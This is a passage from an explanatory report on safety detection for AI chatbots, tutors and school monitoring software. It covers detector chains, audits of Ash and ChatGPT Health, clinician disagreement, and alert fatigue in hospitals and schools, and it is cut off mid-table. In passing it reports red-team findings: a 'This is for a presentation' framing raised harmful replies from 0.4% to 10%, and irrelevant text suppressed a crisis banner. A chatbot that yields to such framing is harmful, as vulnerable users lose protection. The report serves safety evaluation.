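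| Stage | Warranted cases remaining | Other conversations remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | 99,900 |
| Fast classifier | 98 | 4,995 |
| Slower model | 93 | 200 |
| Reviewer | 88 | 10 |

The chain sends the counsellor 98 handovers, 88 of them warranted, whereas the single detector in the earlier example produced 2,093 flags. But the chain misses 12 warranted cases, even though each stage misses at most about 5% of those that reach it.

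Another such stage can only remove flags, so it can't recover missed cases. To catch those, the operator needs a second detector running alongside the first, so that a case is missed only if both detectors miss it. *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes this arrangement in Ash, a therapy chatbot from Slingshot AI. A fast classifier and a slower verifier run separately from the model that talks to the user, and either route can bring up crisis resources.

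### What misleads a detector

| Material | Example | Likely error | What helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fiction and schoolwork | A student asks about Juliet's last speech | Mistaken flag | The assignment and earlier messages |
| Jokes | A gamer writes "I'll kill you" after losing a match | Mistaken flag | The other player's reply |
| Quotation | A member pastes in a threat he has received | Flag on the wrong person | Asking who wrote it |
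| Slang and codes | "kms", "unalive", "SH" | Miss | Recent examples from the operator's own users |
| Indirect wording | "Nobody would notice if I were gone" | Miss | A direct question |
| Slow change | A patient sleeps a little less each week | Miss | A record covering several conversations |

Fiction can also lead the AI to miss a warranted case, because a user in danger may present a real plan as a story. Google's defence in the *Gavalas* case is that the conversations were role-play. A fictional setting should therefore lower a conversation's score without ruling out a handoff, and the AI can ask whether any of the story is about the user.

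*Between Help and Harm* (2025), an evaluation of how language models handle mental health crises, found that they have systematic problems with indirect or ambiguous signals of risk.

Slow change is the hardest to catch, because each message can look harmless on its own. The clinic's patient might mention six hours of sleep one week, five the next and three the week after. A detector that processes only the current conversation cannot pick up the trend, so the operator would have to keep a record of sleep and medication between sessions.

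Less evidence exists for moderation and tutoring than for suicide risk. In 2021, Paul Röttger and colleagues published HateCheck, a set of 3,728 short test posts for software that detects hate speech. The models they tested often flagged posts that quoted hateful language to condemn it. Current large models are much better at telling such posts from hate speech, but a small, fast classifier may still confuse the two. In the gaming community, that mistake could get the victim of a threat banned for reporting it.

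Lynsay Ayer and colleagues at the research organisation RAND studied AI monitoring of students for suicide risk in 2023 and found little data on its accuracy. A school cannot assume that a detector tested on therapy chats will work on chats with an AI tutor, where students write about death in homework on Macbeth and the Holocaust. The school should ask the vendor how the detector performs on coursework.

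### An audit of 20,000 real conversations

Stamatis and colleagues tested Ash's safeguards on 20,000 real conversations with users who had agreed to share their data. Four of the six authors work for Slingshot AI. A separate language model checked every conversation four times for suicidal thoughts or self-harm. When it flagged one that the live classifier had not, two psychologists reviewed the conversation, and a third settled any disagreement.

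| | September 2025 | December 2025 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations in the sample | 10,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| Readings needed for a judge flag | 1 of 4 | 3 of 4 | |
| Judge flagged | 576 | 224 | 800 |
| Live classifier had flagged these too | 300 | 156 | 456 |
| Live classifier had not | 276 | 68 | 344 |
| Psychologists confirmed risk among those | 45 | 35 | 80 |
| User got no crisis resources | 3 | 0 | 3 |

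The live classifier flagged 456 conversations and missed 80 confirmed cases, so it missed at least 15% of cases (80 of 536, if every flagged conversation was a real case). The conversational model gave crisis resources in 77 of those 80, so the second route was well worth having. One user had explained a private code in which shapes stood for things like self-harm and colours for urgency, with red meaning "about to do it". The classifier missed later messages that used only the code, but the conversational model recognised them.

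The published failure rate of 0.38% is 3 divided by the 800 conversations that the judge flagged. The psychologists found no risk in 264 of the 800, and they did not check the 456 that the classifier had also flagged. A more useful rate would divide the failures by the number of these conversations that involved risk. That number is between 80 and 536, depending on how many of the unchecked conversations involved risk, which gives a failure rate between 0.6% and 3.8%.

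The true number of failures may also be higher, because nobody read the other 19,200 conversations. If one in a thousand of them contained a case that Ash missed, there would be about 19 more failures. The December rule probably added to any undercount, since it excluded conversations that the judge had flagged in only one or two readings, which tend to be the ambiguous ones.

*Real-world use and evaluation of a generative AI chatbot*, a study of a chatbot that answers questions about Parkinson's disease, did include a check of conversations the detector had passed. Reviewers confirmed five critical safety events among the conversations an AI had flagged, then read 100 random conversations from the 1,803 it had rated good and found four more. These were errors in the chatbot's answers rather than signs of a user at risk, but the same check would have made the Ash audit much more informative.

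The audit also counted a case as handled if the user saw crisis resources, which is not a handover. In one of the three failures, Ash gave no hotline number, but the user later wrote that the urge to cut had gone away after talking to it. A clinician responsible for that user would probably have wanted to know about the conversation even if Ash had given a number. A clinic that repeats the audit should ask its psychologists whether anyone on the care team needed to hear about the conversation.

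Finally, the audit did not measure the live classifier's mistaken flags. The judge's flags give some idea of the trade-off. The psychologists confirmed risk in 16% of the conversations they read when one reading in four was enough for a flag, and in 51% when three were required.

### Why invented tests give different failure rates

Stamatis and colleagues also gave Ash's conversational model published test prompts. It gave harmful replies 0.4% of the time to ten prompts about self-harm and suicide, each repeated 100 times. When the testers followed up with "This is for a presentation", the rate rose to 10%. In live use, 0.015% of conversations were failures.

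They are right that test sets may misestimate real-world performance, but the test and audit rates measure different things. Every test prompt was about a dangerous subject, while most live conversations involved no risk. The tests also left out the classifier and counted harmful replies, whereas the audit counted missing crisis resources.

The share of a detector's flags that are correct depends on how common real cases are among the messages it screens. *Training an AI Chatbot to Manage Health in Underserved Populations* reports that 98% of a crisis detector's flags were correct on 178 test messages, of which 104 were crises. At the tutor's base rate of one in a thousand, only about 3% of the same detector's flags would be correct.

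Simulated users may also never say what the detector is supposed to catch. *Large Language Model–Based Behavioral Activation Chatbot for Young People With Depression* gave some of its simulated users suicidal thoughts, but none disclosed them in 48 sessions. The chatbot got the top safety rating in 44 of those sessions, though nothing had triggered its crisis protocol.

Warranted cases are usually harder to detect in real transcripts than in synthetic ones. On synthetic conversations, the checker in *Automated Safety Testing and Reporting Application for Conversational Safety Monitoring* agreed perfectly with experts about users' signs of self-harm. On 100 real transcripts from a German youth helpline, *Large Language Models in Automated Suicide Risk Factor Monitoring* reports that a language model identified at most 44% of high-risk ratings. The models and rating scales differed, so the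 type of text explains only part of this gap. Synthetic conversations are still useful for testing before launch, when no live conversations exist, and for testing dangers too rare to appear in a sample.

### Missed emergencies in ChatGPT Health

Detection can also fail after the AI has noticed the danger. In January 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions. Within days, an independent team led from the Mount Sinai hospital system in New York tested it. The team wrote 60 patient descriptions and varied each in 16 ways, such as by race, sex and whether a friend had played down the symptoms (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026, *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*). The chatbot had to choose how soon each patient should see a doctor.

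OpenAI's product recommended seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, instead of going to the emergency department, in 33 of 64 responses to emergencies (52%). It also recommended more care than necessary in 83 of 128 responses to non-urgent cases, though it never sent those patients to the emergency department. In an asthma case, it described an early sign of respiratory failure, then discounted it because the patient could still speak in full sentences. OpenAI has said the product "isn't intended for diagnosis or treatment", according to Healthcare Brew (2026).

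The 52% figure comes from only four descriptions of two conditions, asthma and a complication of diabetes. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 misses. In another 128 responses, the chatbot missed none of the textbook emergencies, such as stroke.

The test's format also mattered. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) gave the same four descriptions to six other models. The models under-rated 17% of the emergencies in the original multiple-choice format. They under-rated 50% when the researchers rewrote the descriptions in patients' language and allowed free-text answers, and 21% when the researchers asked for a single letter instead. The researchers declared no competing interests.

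Every free-text "miss" told the patient to be seen the same day, but the scoring counted this as care within 24 to 48 hours. Most of these answers also gave conditions for going to the emergency department at once, such as a high glucose reading. A clinician who checked the answers disagreed with the original team that the asthma case was clearly an emergency. The 52% is therefore a poor estimate of how often ChatGPT Health would miss emergencies in use. "Go to hospital if your glucose is high" is sensible advice, but an operator's software has to turn it into a decision about a handover. The software should wait briefly for the reading and alert a clinician if none comes.

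The results for ChatGPT Health's crisis banner are more worrying, because they do not depend on how anyone scored an answer. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested 14 descriptions of patients with suicidal thoughts, and the banner appeared for only four. It was less reliable for patients who had named a method than for those who had not. For a man who had thought about taking a lot of pills, the banner appeared in all 16 responses when the description gave only his symptoms, but in none when the description also included normal blood test results. An operator can look for this kind of fault by adding irrelevant text to a warranted case and checking that the flag remains.

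### When the AI has to ask

Chatbots may be better at noticing risk than at asking about it. The best evidence comes from VERA-MH, an automated test by the mental health company Spring Health of how chatbots respond to suicidal users. Its validation study, *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026), used language models to play ten invented users in 90 conversations with general-purpose chatbots. Three clinicians rated each conversation on whether the chatbot detected the risk, asked about it, guided the user to human care, stayed supportive and kept within the limits of an AI.

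The journal version of *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* reports that only 1.5% of clinicians' ratings faulted a chatbot for failing to flag risk, but 53.3% faulted it for failing to find out whether the user was having suicidal thoughts or was currently unsafe. An operator could considerably improve the third stage of its chain by requiring the chatbot to ask about this.

A language model also rated the conversations. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, its agreement with the clinicians' majority view was 0.81, and the clinicians' agreement with one another was 0.77. But the four models tested as raters caught only 77 to 85% of the behaviour the clinicians considered potentially harmful. A model can sort thousands of test conversations this way, but people should also read some of those it approves. All the authors work for Spring Health and hold equity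 in it, and the clinicians were its employees.

The AI also has to keep the conversation going. In *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk* (2025), Judd, Vaz and colleagues from UL Research Institutes and Sentio University had 43 therapists and trainees play patients who revealed one risk factor after another to an open model, OLMo-2-32b. As the signs of risk accumulated, the model became less likely to invite further discussion. The researchers tested only this model, which is now old. If an operator's AI does the same, the later stages of the chain get less information about the users in most danger.

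A user's denial of suicidal intent should not close a case. MindSite News' *Chatbot Safety* (2026) calls the Ash results reassuring, but also notes that most people who die by suicide deny suicidal intent when asked. Suppose a flagged user has a 5% chance of being at serious risk, 60% of users at serious risk deny it, and 2% of the others wrongly appear to say yes. Asking is then useful mainly for identifying the users who say yes, because a "yes" raises the chance of serious risk to 51%, while a "no" lowers it only to about 3%.

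### How clinicians' disagreement limits a detector

A detector can catch nearly every warranted case if its operator accepts enough mistaken flags. In one experiment, five clinical experts labelled 200 segments of real conversations with a mental health chatbot. Researchers then gave one language model five prompts, each more sensitive than the last. The share of crisis segments the model missed fell from 87% to zero, while mistaken flags rose. Most of the errors were on segments where the experts disagreed.

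This disagreement limits how closely a detector can match clinicians' individual judgements. If three clinicians out of five would hand over a conversation and two would not, no detector can agree with more than three of them. Suppose the clinicians are unanimous on 60 conversations out of 100 and split three to two on the other 40. A detector can then agree with a randomly chosen clinician at most (60 × 1 + 40 × 0.6) ÷ 100, or 84%, of the time. A vendor can still report 100% accuracy against the majority view, because that measure leaves out the clinicians who disagreed.

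Clinicians often disagree more than this. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues, 2026), 50 clinicians used a four-level scale to judge how urgently 112 invented psychiatric patients needed care. The cases included psychosis and eating disorders as well as suicide risk. Two clinicians judging the same case agreed 63% of the time, and in only 62 cases did at least three-quarters of the clinicians judging the case choose the same level. Physical medicine can be just as uncertain. In *Should we leave paediatric emergency triage to artificial intelligence?*, nurses chose the same urgency level as physicians for 53% of children.

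Raters agree more when the questions are narrower. The psychologists in the Ash audit agreed on 97% of conversations, but they only had to judge whether risk was present and whether Ash had given crisis resources. Training raters also helps. The *VERA-MH Concept Paper* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2025) describes an early trial in which clinicians' ratings were inconsistent, so Spring Health revised the rating guide and trained the raters. Even afterwards, the most common disagreement was between one clinician who saw best practice and another who saw a high potential for harm.

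The definition of a case can matter even more. *Prevalence of Mental Health Discussions in Publicly Available Generative AI Conversations* found that 0.21% of 620,699 chatbot conversations were about mental health under a strict definition and 4.90% under a broad one. A school that asks for alerts about "wellbeing concerns" could get many times more alerts than one that asks for "statements of intent to harm oneself or others".

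The 15 chatbots that Weilnhammer and colleagues tested under-rated 5.5% of the emergencies. The rate was 8.1% for cases that at least three-quarters of clinicians considered emergencies, so disagreement among clinicians does not excuse these misses. The chatbots often recognised that a patient was deteriorating badly but recommended waiting a day or two because the patient was not suicidal or violent. Of their 786 errors, 763 rated a case as more urgent than it was. The UK AI Security Institute funded the study. Microsoft, which sells a competing chatbot, paid for the clinicians' ratings and employs three of the co-authors.

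The chatbots generally ranked the cases in a sensible order and differed mainly in where they set the cutoffs between levels. An operator can compare a model's ratings with those of the operator's own clinicians and adjust the cutoffs accordingly. The operator should not rely on the model's stated confidence, which was high for all 23 missed emergencies.

Operators should keep each clinician's label as well as the majority view, and check the detector separately on cases where the clinicians agreed and cases where they disagreed. They should fix the detector if it misses a case that the clinicians agreed was dangerous. In a disputed case, the AI can ask another question or offer to connect the user with someone, which does little harm if the clinicians who saw no danger were right.

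## False alarms and the people who receive them

A detector can flag thousands of conversations in an hour, but a counsellor can properly look into only a handful. If most of the flagged conversations turn out to be harmless, she develops alert fatigue and may overlook the one about a student in danger. Hospitals have studied this problem for decades because patient monitors sound alarms all day. Less research exists on schools, but their situation is closer to that of the tutoring AI because software already scans what students write.

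### How people come to ignore alerts

In 1995 James Bliss and colleagues published an experiment in which alarms of known reliability interrupted people working on a demanding task. Most participants did what psychologists call probability matching, answering about the same share of alarms as were likely to be real. If a quarter of the alarms were real, they answered about a quarter.

Matching works badly when the recipient cannot tell which alerts are real without opening them. Suppose one counsellor received all 2,093 weekly flags in the school example, 95 of them warranted. If she opened 4.5% of the flags at random, to match the share that were warranted, she would read about 95 and find about four warranted cases. The detector would still be 95% sensitive, but the school would respond to only 4% of the warranted cases.

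People usually do better than chance when choosing which alerts to handle first. In *Exploring alarm fatigue among clinical nurses through a human factors engineering framework*, nurses said they put alarms from emergency patients first when short-staffed. A counsellor would likewise open the alerts about students she already worries about. That is sensible, but it doesn't help students who have never worried anyone, and alerts exist largely to find such students.

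Some recipients eventually turn the alerts off. Drew, Harris and colleagues write in *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (2014) that hospital staff may silence alarms from the central station without checking the patient, or disable them permanently. A teacher can do the same with an email rule that moves every alert from the tutor into a folder, and the operator would probably never know.

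### What hospitals have measured

Drew and colleagues recorded every monitor alarm in five intensive care units in San Francisco in March 2013. The monitors sounded 381,560 audible alarms, or 187 per bed per day, about one every eight minutes. Nurse researchers checked 12,671 alarms that warned of one of six serious heart-rhythm problems and found that 88.8% were false. Even among the 168 true alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a dangerously fast rhythm, 93% were for episodes too short to need treatment.

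Other hospitals report similar or larger numbers. *Detecting False Alarms by Analyzing Alarm-Context Information* cites an average of 350 alerts per bed per day at Johns Hopkins, and 771 in one of its units. It also describes a week in a children's intensive care unit when 68% of alarms were false, only 5% led to a change in treatment, and staff set off the rest while handling patients or equipment.

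The share of useless alarms depends on what researchers count as useless. For *Video analysis of factors associated with response time to physiologic monitor alarms*, Bonafide, Localio and Holmes (2017) filmed nurses at a children's hospital in Philadelphia. According to HealthDay's *Chronic Alarm Fatigue Key Determinant of Response Time* (2017), almost all of the 11,745 alarms were valid, meaning the monitor had measured correctly, but only 50 were critical. Similarly, an alert that correctly reports a sad poem may be no more use to a school counsellor than a mistaken one, so a vendor's accuracy figure can be high even if the alerts are a nuisance.

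Doctors get warnings too, when they prescribe drugs that may interact. A 2006 review by Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues found that doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of drug-safety alerts. In a 2003 study of primary care led by Saul Weingart, doctors overrode 89% of the warnings about high-severity interactions. An override can be reasonable, for example when the doctor knows that the patient has taken both drugs safely for years. Karen Nanji and colleagues examined overrides in 2014 and judged about half of them appropriate.

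It is harder to show that useless alarms make people slower. The nurses in Philadelphia typically took more than ten minutes to respond, though they reached the most urgent alarms in about a minute. Fierce Healthcare's *Alarm fatigue* reports that nurses responded faster when they were early in a shift, had less than a year's experience, had only one patient, or had already answered an alarm that needed intervention. These patterns are consistent with alert fatigue, but a nurse at the end of a shift would be tired even without the alarms, and a nurse with one patient has less work to interrupt.

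The most direct way to test whether useless alarms slow nurses down is to measure response times after a run of them. A smaller 2015 study by Bonafide's group found that response times rose with the number of such alarms in the previous two hours. The 2017 study looked for the same pattern and did not find it. Hospitals therefore have excellent counts of alarms and good evidence that responses are slow, but mixed evidence that the alarms are the cause.

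The evidence linking alarm fatigue to deaths comes from investigations of individual cases. Drew and colleagues describe one, reported in the press in 2010, in which a patient's monitor gave several low-heart-rate alarms before a cardiac arrest. Nobody on the unit recalled hearing them, and federal investigators concluded that alarm fatigue had contributed to the death. That inference is plausible, but nobody can say whether the patient would have survived on a quieter unit.

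### Lawrence, Kansas

The school district in Lawrence switched on Gaggle's monitoring of student accounts on 20 November 2023. At a board meeting three weeks later, the superintendent apologised to staff. The Lawrence Journal-World's *New security system that monitors students’ computer use has ‘inundated’ district* reports that Gaggle produced 408 detections in its first few weeks, of which 188 became alerts, only nine of them in the urgent tier.

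A single intensive-care bed in San Francisco produced about that many alarms in a day. But a nurse can often check a monitor at a glance, while a principal who gets an alert may have to read a student's writing, find a parent's number and make a difficult call. Kansas law also required parental consent before a mental health evaluation, so staff could do little about possible suicidal thoughts until they had reached a parent. An operator should therefore estimate the hours of work its alerts will create as well as the number of alerts.

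The district had also prepared badly for the alerts, which many staff assumed would be rare. It had put mental health staff on the contact lists without training them, and some did not know what the notifications were. Alerts that could have waited until the next working day reached people in the evening and at weekends. The school board had approved the software without discussion.

Gaggle was still a great improvement on the district's older keyword filter, which made 546,572 detections over the same weeks.

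An Associated Press investigation later obtained ten months of the district's records. Lurye (2025), in *Schools are using AI to spy on students*, reports that Gaggle alerted the district to more than 1,200 incidents and that school officials considered almost two-thirds of them non-issues. More than 200 of these false alarms came from homework. About one alert in three was useful, far better than the one in 22 in the school example, largely because Gaggle's reviewers had already removed most of the mistaken flags. However, officials may have counted an alert as useful if it merited a quiet word with the student, a much lower standard than a warranted case.

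The false alarms affected students as well as staff. Officials called students from a photography class to the principal's office because Gaggle had flagged their work for nudity. The software had already deleted the pictures from the students' accounts, so only students with backups could show that it was wrong. Gaggle flagged another student for editing a friend's college essay that contained the words "mental health".

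School officials also say the software detected dozens of imminent threats of suicide or violence, and Lawrence might reasonably accept 800 false alarms to find dozens of students in danger. But the records do not include what happened to those students, so it is unclear from them whether the students were in danger.

Nine current and former students sued the district in August 2025, arguing that the monitoring was an illegal search. They allege that Gaggle often intercepted messages in which students asked teachers, counsellors or parents for help (Lawrence Journal-World, *Lawrence school district sued in federal court*, 2025). If so, the software delayed some of the messages it was meant to bring to the school's attention. The district has since switched to another monitoring company, and a jury trial is due in January 2027 (Schneider, *Kansas students win records battle in ongoing AI lawsuit*,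 2026).

A false alarm can do much more harm when the school involves the police. In Tennessee, Gaggle flagged a 13-year-old girl's offensive joke to classmates who had been teasing her about her complexion. State law required schools to report any threat of mass violence to the police, and she spent the night in jail. Gaggle's chief executive told Lurye that he wished the school had treated it as "a teachable moment". A vendor selling alerts in such a state knows that schools must report these threats, so it ought to show them the whole exchange and not only the sentence that triggered the flag.

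In Polk County, Florida, nearly 500 Gaggle alerts over four years led to 72 involuntary hospitalisations, about one for every seven alerts. Some of those students may have needed to be in hospital, but nobody can tell how many without a clinical review of the cases.

### Keyword flags at scale

Lawrence received its alerts after people had read them. *GoGuardian*, by Maass, Barnett and Kelley, describes what happens when nobody reads the alerts first. The three work with the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a US digital-rights group. They asked 27 school districts for records of the web pages that GoGuardian's software had flagged, and ten supplied at least some data.

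In a Californian district with about 4,400 students, the software flagged 9,387 page visits in six days, more than two per student. More than 1,000 of those flags came from searches for unblocked video games. The software also flagged the Texas driver's handbook for the word "cocaine" and the Book of Genesis because Adam and Eve are "naked". In its guides, GoGuardian acknowledges "unnecessary and often times innocuous noise" and says that some larger districts can get more than 50,000 alerts a day.

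Nobody can read 50,000 alerts a day, so staff will see almost none of them. The study is weaker evidence about AI conversations because it covers a web-page keyword filter, which cannot use context as a language model can, and because EFF chose its examples to make a case against monitoring. GoGuardian sells a separate product, Beacon, for detecting suicide risk.

### Claims of lives saved

Gaggle publishes its totals each year. The table gives those for the 2024–25 school year, from Gaggle's *2025 Student Safety Report* (2025).

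| Stage | Number | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Items of student content that the software analysed | 6.9 billion | |
| Items that people reviewed | 8.7 million | 0.13% |
| Incidents that Gaggle sent to districts | 482,203 | 5.5% |
| Emergency phone calls | 26,855 | 5.6% |
| "Lives saved" | 1,088 | 4.1% |

The first four rows count Gaggle's actions, while the last is a claim about what would have happened without them. Education Week (2021) reports that Gaggle's earlier total of 1,408 lives saved included both cases that districts reported back to it and flagged content that contained a "clear and definitive" suicide plan. Finding such a plan is valuable, but most people who make one do not die by suicide.

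Gaggle's *Guardian Angel Or Big Brother?* reports on a survey the company commissioned. Educators who use monitoring software credited it with preventing a median of one suicide for every 200 students over two years, which the paper calculates as 19 suicides in an average district of 3,700 students. The suicide rate among Americans aged 15 to 19 is roughly 11 per 100,000 a year, so a district of that size would expect fewer than one suicide in two years even if all its students were in that age group. The educators therefore cannot have prevented 19 suicides, though they may well have been frightened for that many students.

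In the same survey, Gaggle's customers put the median share of false alerts at 15%, against nearly 65% in the Lawrence records. I would not average the two figures, because the customers were estimating from memory, while the records covered every alert in one district. The customers also put the share of missed cases at zero, but recipients cannot know this because they see only what the software flags.

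GoGuardian claims that counties using its software have 26% lower youth suicide rates, according to The Pitch's *Some Missouri schools use AI, digital tools to prevent suicides*. It also points to Neosho, a Missouri district that averaged two student suicides a year before adopting Beacon and has had none since. A district with that average would have no suicides in about 14% of years by chance. Several such years in a row are harder to attribute to chance, but districts often buy this software after an unusually bad period, when suicides would probably have fallen anyway.

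Comparing many places over time is a better method. *A National Evaluation of GoGuardian Beacon and Youth Suicide Trends* compares suicide rates from 2018 to 2022 in 65 counties with sustained Beacon use and 1,236 without it. This design removes fixed differences between the two groups, but not the effects of other things that changed at the same time. For example, a county that kept paying for Beacon may also have hired more counsellors. Including only sustained users may also leave out places that dropped the software because it was not helping.

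RAND researchers found little data on the accuracy of student-monitoring software. According to K-12 Dive, school staff and health workers told them the software had identified students at imminent risk whom other programmes would have missed. But the researchers wrote in TIME that nobody had documented what happened to the students it flagged, and concluded that it was unclear whether the benefits outweighed the risks. EFF cites RAND's work as showing that monitoring may do more harm than good, which puts more weight on the harms than the researchers did.

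To support a claim of a low false-alarm rate, a vendor could have independent clinicians judge a random sample of its alerts, with the surrounding text, and publish the result. To support a claim of lives saved, it could start the service in different districts in random order and compare them. This trial would need about three million students in each group for a year to have an 80% chance of detecting a one-fifth fall in a suicide rate of 11 per 100,000, and more to allow for differences between districts. GoGuardian was monitoring more than 9.5 million accounts by 2021, so there are enough students for a trial of this size. A trial that measured hospital treatment for self-harm, which is much more common than suicide, could be smaller.

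### The reviewers

Human review moves much of the burden from the recipient to the reviewer. If each of the 8.7 million items that Gaggle's staff checked took 30 seconds, the work would occupy about 40 people full-time for a year. Most conversations with an AI take much longer than 30 seconds to read.

Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* reports that OpenAI's investigators at first looked for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, and did not search conversations for signs of self-harm or distress. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a "tiny group" that faced millions of messages and could not keep up with the disturbing ones. One member, whom the article calls Sarah, felt that she read people's diaries for a living.

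A backlog can appear well before a team is fully occupied. Under a standard queueing model with one reviewer, flags arriving at random and reading times that vary a good deal:

average wait = average reading time × u ÷ (1 − u)

If a conversation takes five minutes to read and flags take up 75% of a reviewer's time, the average wait is 15 minutes. If they take up 95% of her time, the average wait is 95 minutes. Spare time keeps the wait short, though a manager who sees reviewers idle for a quarter of the shift may want to cut staff.

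Reviewers lose attention too, particularly when real cases are rare. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to search cluttered images for a target. Participants missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in a hundred did. Reading a conversation is a different task, but a reviewer who has dismissed 99 harmless flags in a row may well dismiss the next one too quickly. Airports deal with this by projecting fictitious weapons into the X-ray images of real bags. The AI's operator can add test cases with known answers to the review queue, as long as the software prevents them from triggering a real handover.

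The material itself can harm the people who read it. In a 2024 study of content moderators, Ruth Spence and colleagues found that over a quarter had moderate to severe psychological distress, and that those who saw distressing material more often were more distressed. The study surveyed moderators only once, so it cannot prove that the work caused the distress. In 2020 Facebook agreed, without admitting wrongdoing, to pay $52 million to American moderators who said the job had damaged their mental health.

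Most of these moderators dealt with images and video as well as text. A reviewer of AI conversations sees fewer violent images but may spend an hour reading messages from one person in despair, and usually never learns what happened to that person. The operator should limit each reviewer's daily hours on this work, have a supervisor available, and tell reviewers the outcome where it can. The gaming community's volunteer moderators have no employer to arrange this, which is another reason to send threats and suicidal messages to the platform's paid staff.

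### Reducing the number of alerts

Human review is the most effective remedy for false alarms. Gaggle's reviewers forward only about one in 18 items they see. But they may not know that a class is reading *Macbeth*, so the school should tell them about such assignments. A backlog can also delay a correct alert until it is useless.

*The Alongside Digital Wellness Program for Youth* describes how the company's school chatbot checks with a student before alerting staff. The chatbot says that it is concerned about serious harm and asks whether it has understood correctly. If the student says yes and confirms a severe problem, the system emails and texts school staff. If the student says no, a clinician reads the chat within 24 hours. This spares staff many alerts about song lyrics, but a student hiding a plan will also say no, and a day is too long to leave that conversation unread. The clinician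 should read flagged chats with a high risk score immediately, whatever the student answered.

Sorting alerts by severity also helps. In 2009 Marilyn Paterno and colleagues compared two hospitals that used the same drug-interaction warnings, but only one hospital sorted them into tiers. Doctors at that hospital accepted 29% of the moderately severe warnings, compared with 10% at the other. They also accepted all of the most severe ones, but the software required them to. Because the study compared only two hospitals, some of the difference may have had other causes.

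Tiers stop being informative if nearly every alert falls into the same one. In Lawrence, about 95% of alerts were in the middle tier. A vendor that fears blame for missing a case may also grade doubtful cases as urgent, until recipients trust the urgent tier no more than the others.

Forcing the recipient to respond also has risks. In a trial published in 2010, Brian Strom and colleagues tested a warning that made it almost impossible to prescribe two interacting drugs together. The warning prevented far more of these prescriptions than normal practice did, but the researchers stopped the trial early because four patients had gone without treatment they needed.

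Repeated alerts are good ones to cut. Jessica Ancker and colleagues reported in 2017 that 112 primary care clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a reminder for each additional one they received during a visit, and that acceptance also fell as the share of repeats rose. If the student mentions her low mood in six conversations, the counsellor should therefore get one alert that the system keeps up to date. But if she mentions pills in the seventh, the counsellor may not notice the update. The system has to sound the merged alert again whenever the grade rises, or when the user mentions a method, a time or something already done.

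A short delay can remove alerts that would resolve themselves. *Evaluation of Pulse Oximetry Alarm Fatigue and the Impact of SpO2 Thresholds* reports that 87% of 565,413 alarms in a Kenyan newborn unit lasted 30 seconds or less. An AI tutor can wait for the student's next message before flagging "I'm dead", provided that it sends the flag if she does not reply within a minute or two. Delays may not be enough by themselves. *Changes in Default Alarm Settings and Standard In-Service are Insufficient* describes an American cardiac unit that added a ten-second delay to one alarm, switched off several others and trained its nurses, and reports that these changes were not enough.

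Low-tier alerts can go into a digest, as Playlab's do. The best trial evidence is about ordinary phone notifications, not alerts about people in danger. In a 2019 study, Nicholas Fitz and colleagues randomly assigned 237 people to different notification schedules for two weeks. Those who got their notifications in three batches a day felt more attentive and less stressed than those who got them as usual. If a weekly digest has 1,000 flags and the detector has graded one in 500 too low, it contains two urgent cases, perhaps below the point where the counsellor stops reading. The software should regrade each case when the user writes again and move it out of the digest if the grade rises. The digest should list the most serious cases first, and with an interval as long as Playlab's 72 hours, a reviewer should look through it every day.

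An operator can also cap the number of alerts each recipient gets. This is the riskiest of these remedies, and I know of no trial of it for safety alerts. A counsellor who gets three alerts a day on average will get more than five on about one day in 12 by chance alone. After a student's death, when many classmates are in distress, the counsellor could get dozens. A cap must therefore send the excess alerts to somebody else, and urgent cases should not count towards it.

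The Philadelphia nurses who had already dealt with an alarm that needed intervention responded faster to later ones, so it may help to tell a counsellor when one of her alerts turned out to matter, which takes little effort. Recipients should also record what each alert led to. RAND's researchers advise schools to track false positives, disciplinary action and police involvement, according to District Administration. But a busy counsellor will click whatever closes the alert fastest, and may record a non-issue because the student denied everything. The form should include a "don't know yet" option and a follow-up two weeks later.

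Making each alert quicker to judge also helps. In *Faster clinical response to the onset of adverse events*, nurses in a simulated hospital unit took a median of 8.1 minutes to respond to alarms that needed action, and 3.3 minutes when they wore a smartwatch that helped them check what each alarm was about. Training alone did less in *Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management*, where nurses silenced, delayed or ignored 61% of alarms before they received a manual and 53% afterwards. A tutor's alert should therefore show the worrying passage, the messages around it and the reason for the grade, so the counsellor does not have to log in to another system to find them.

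Remedies of this kind do not remove the work that correct alerts create. The school district's full detection chain sends its counsellors 98 handovers a week, 88 of them warranted. If each takes 45 minutes, the total is about 74 hours, or the working week of two full-time counsellors. A district that cannot provide those hours has to send some cases elsewhere or raise its threshold. Any calculation of the best threshold has to include the attention that each additional alert takes.

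## Privacy, disclosure and trust

Alerts take up their recipients' attention and may also change what users are willing to write. Suppose 100 students in the district would tell the tutor they were thinking of suicide if they believed nobody else would read it. The full detection chain catches 88% of warranted cases, so it would find 88 of these students. If a notice about alerts led 36 of them to keep quiet, the chain would find only about 56 of the remaining 64.

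share of students found = share who disclose × sensitivity

The district would probably not notice the loss. The 36 silent students produce no conversation to hand over, so nobody counts them as misses, and the measured sensitivity stays at 88%. These students also lose the tutor's reply, including the helpline number. The figure of 36 comes from a study of American soldiers described below, and the number for a school tutor could be much higher or lower.

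### Experiments on confidentiality

*Influence of physician confidentiality assurances on adolescents' willingness to disclose information* (Ford and colleagues, 1997) describes a randomised trial in which 562 students at three Californian high schools heard one of three versions of a recorded doctor's appointment. The versions differed only in what the doctor said about confidentiality. The students then answered an anonymous questionnaire.

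| What the doctor promised | Students willing to return to this doctor |
|---|---|
| Did not mention confidentiality | 53% |
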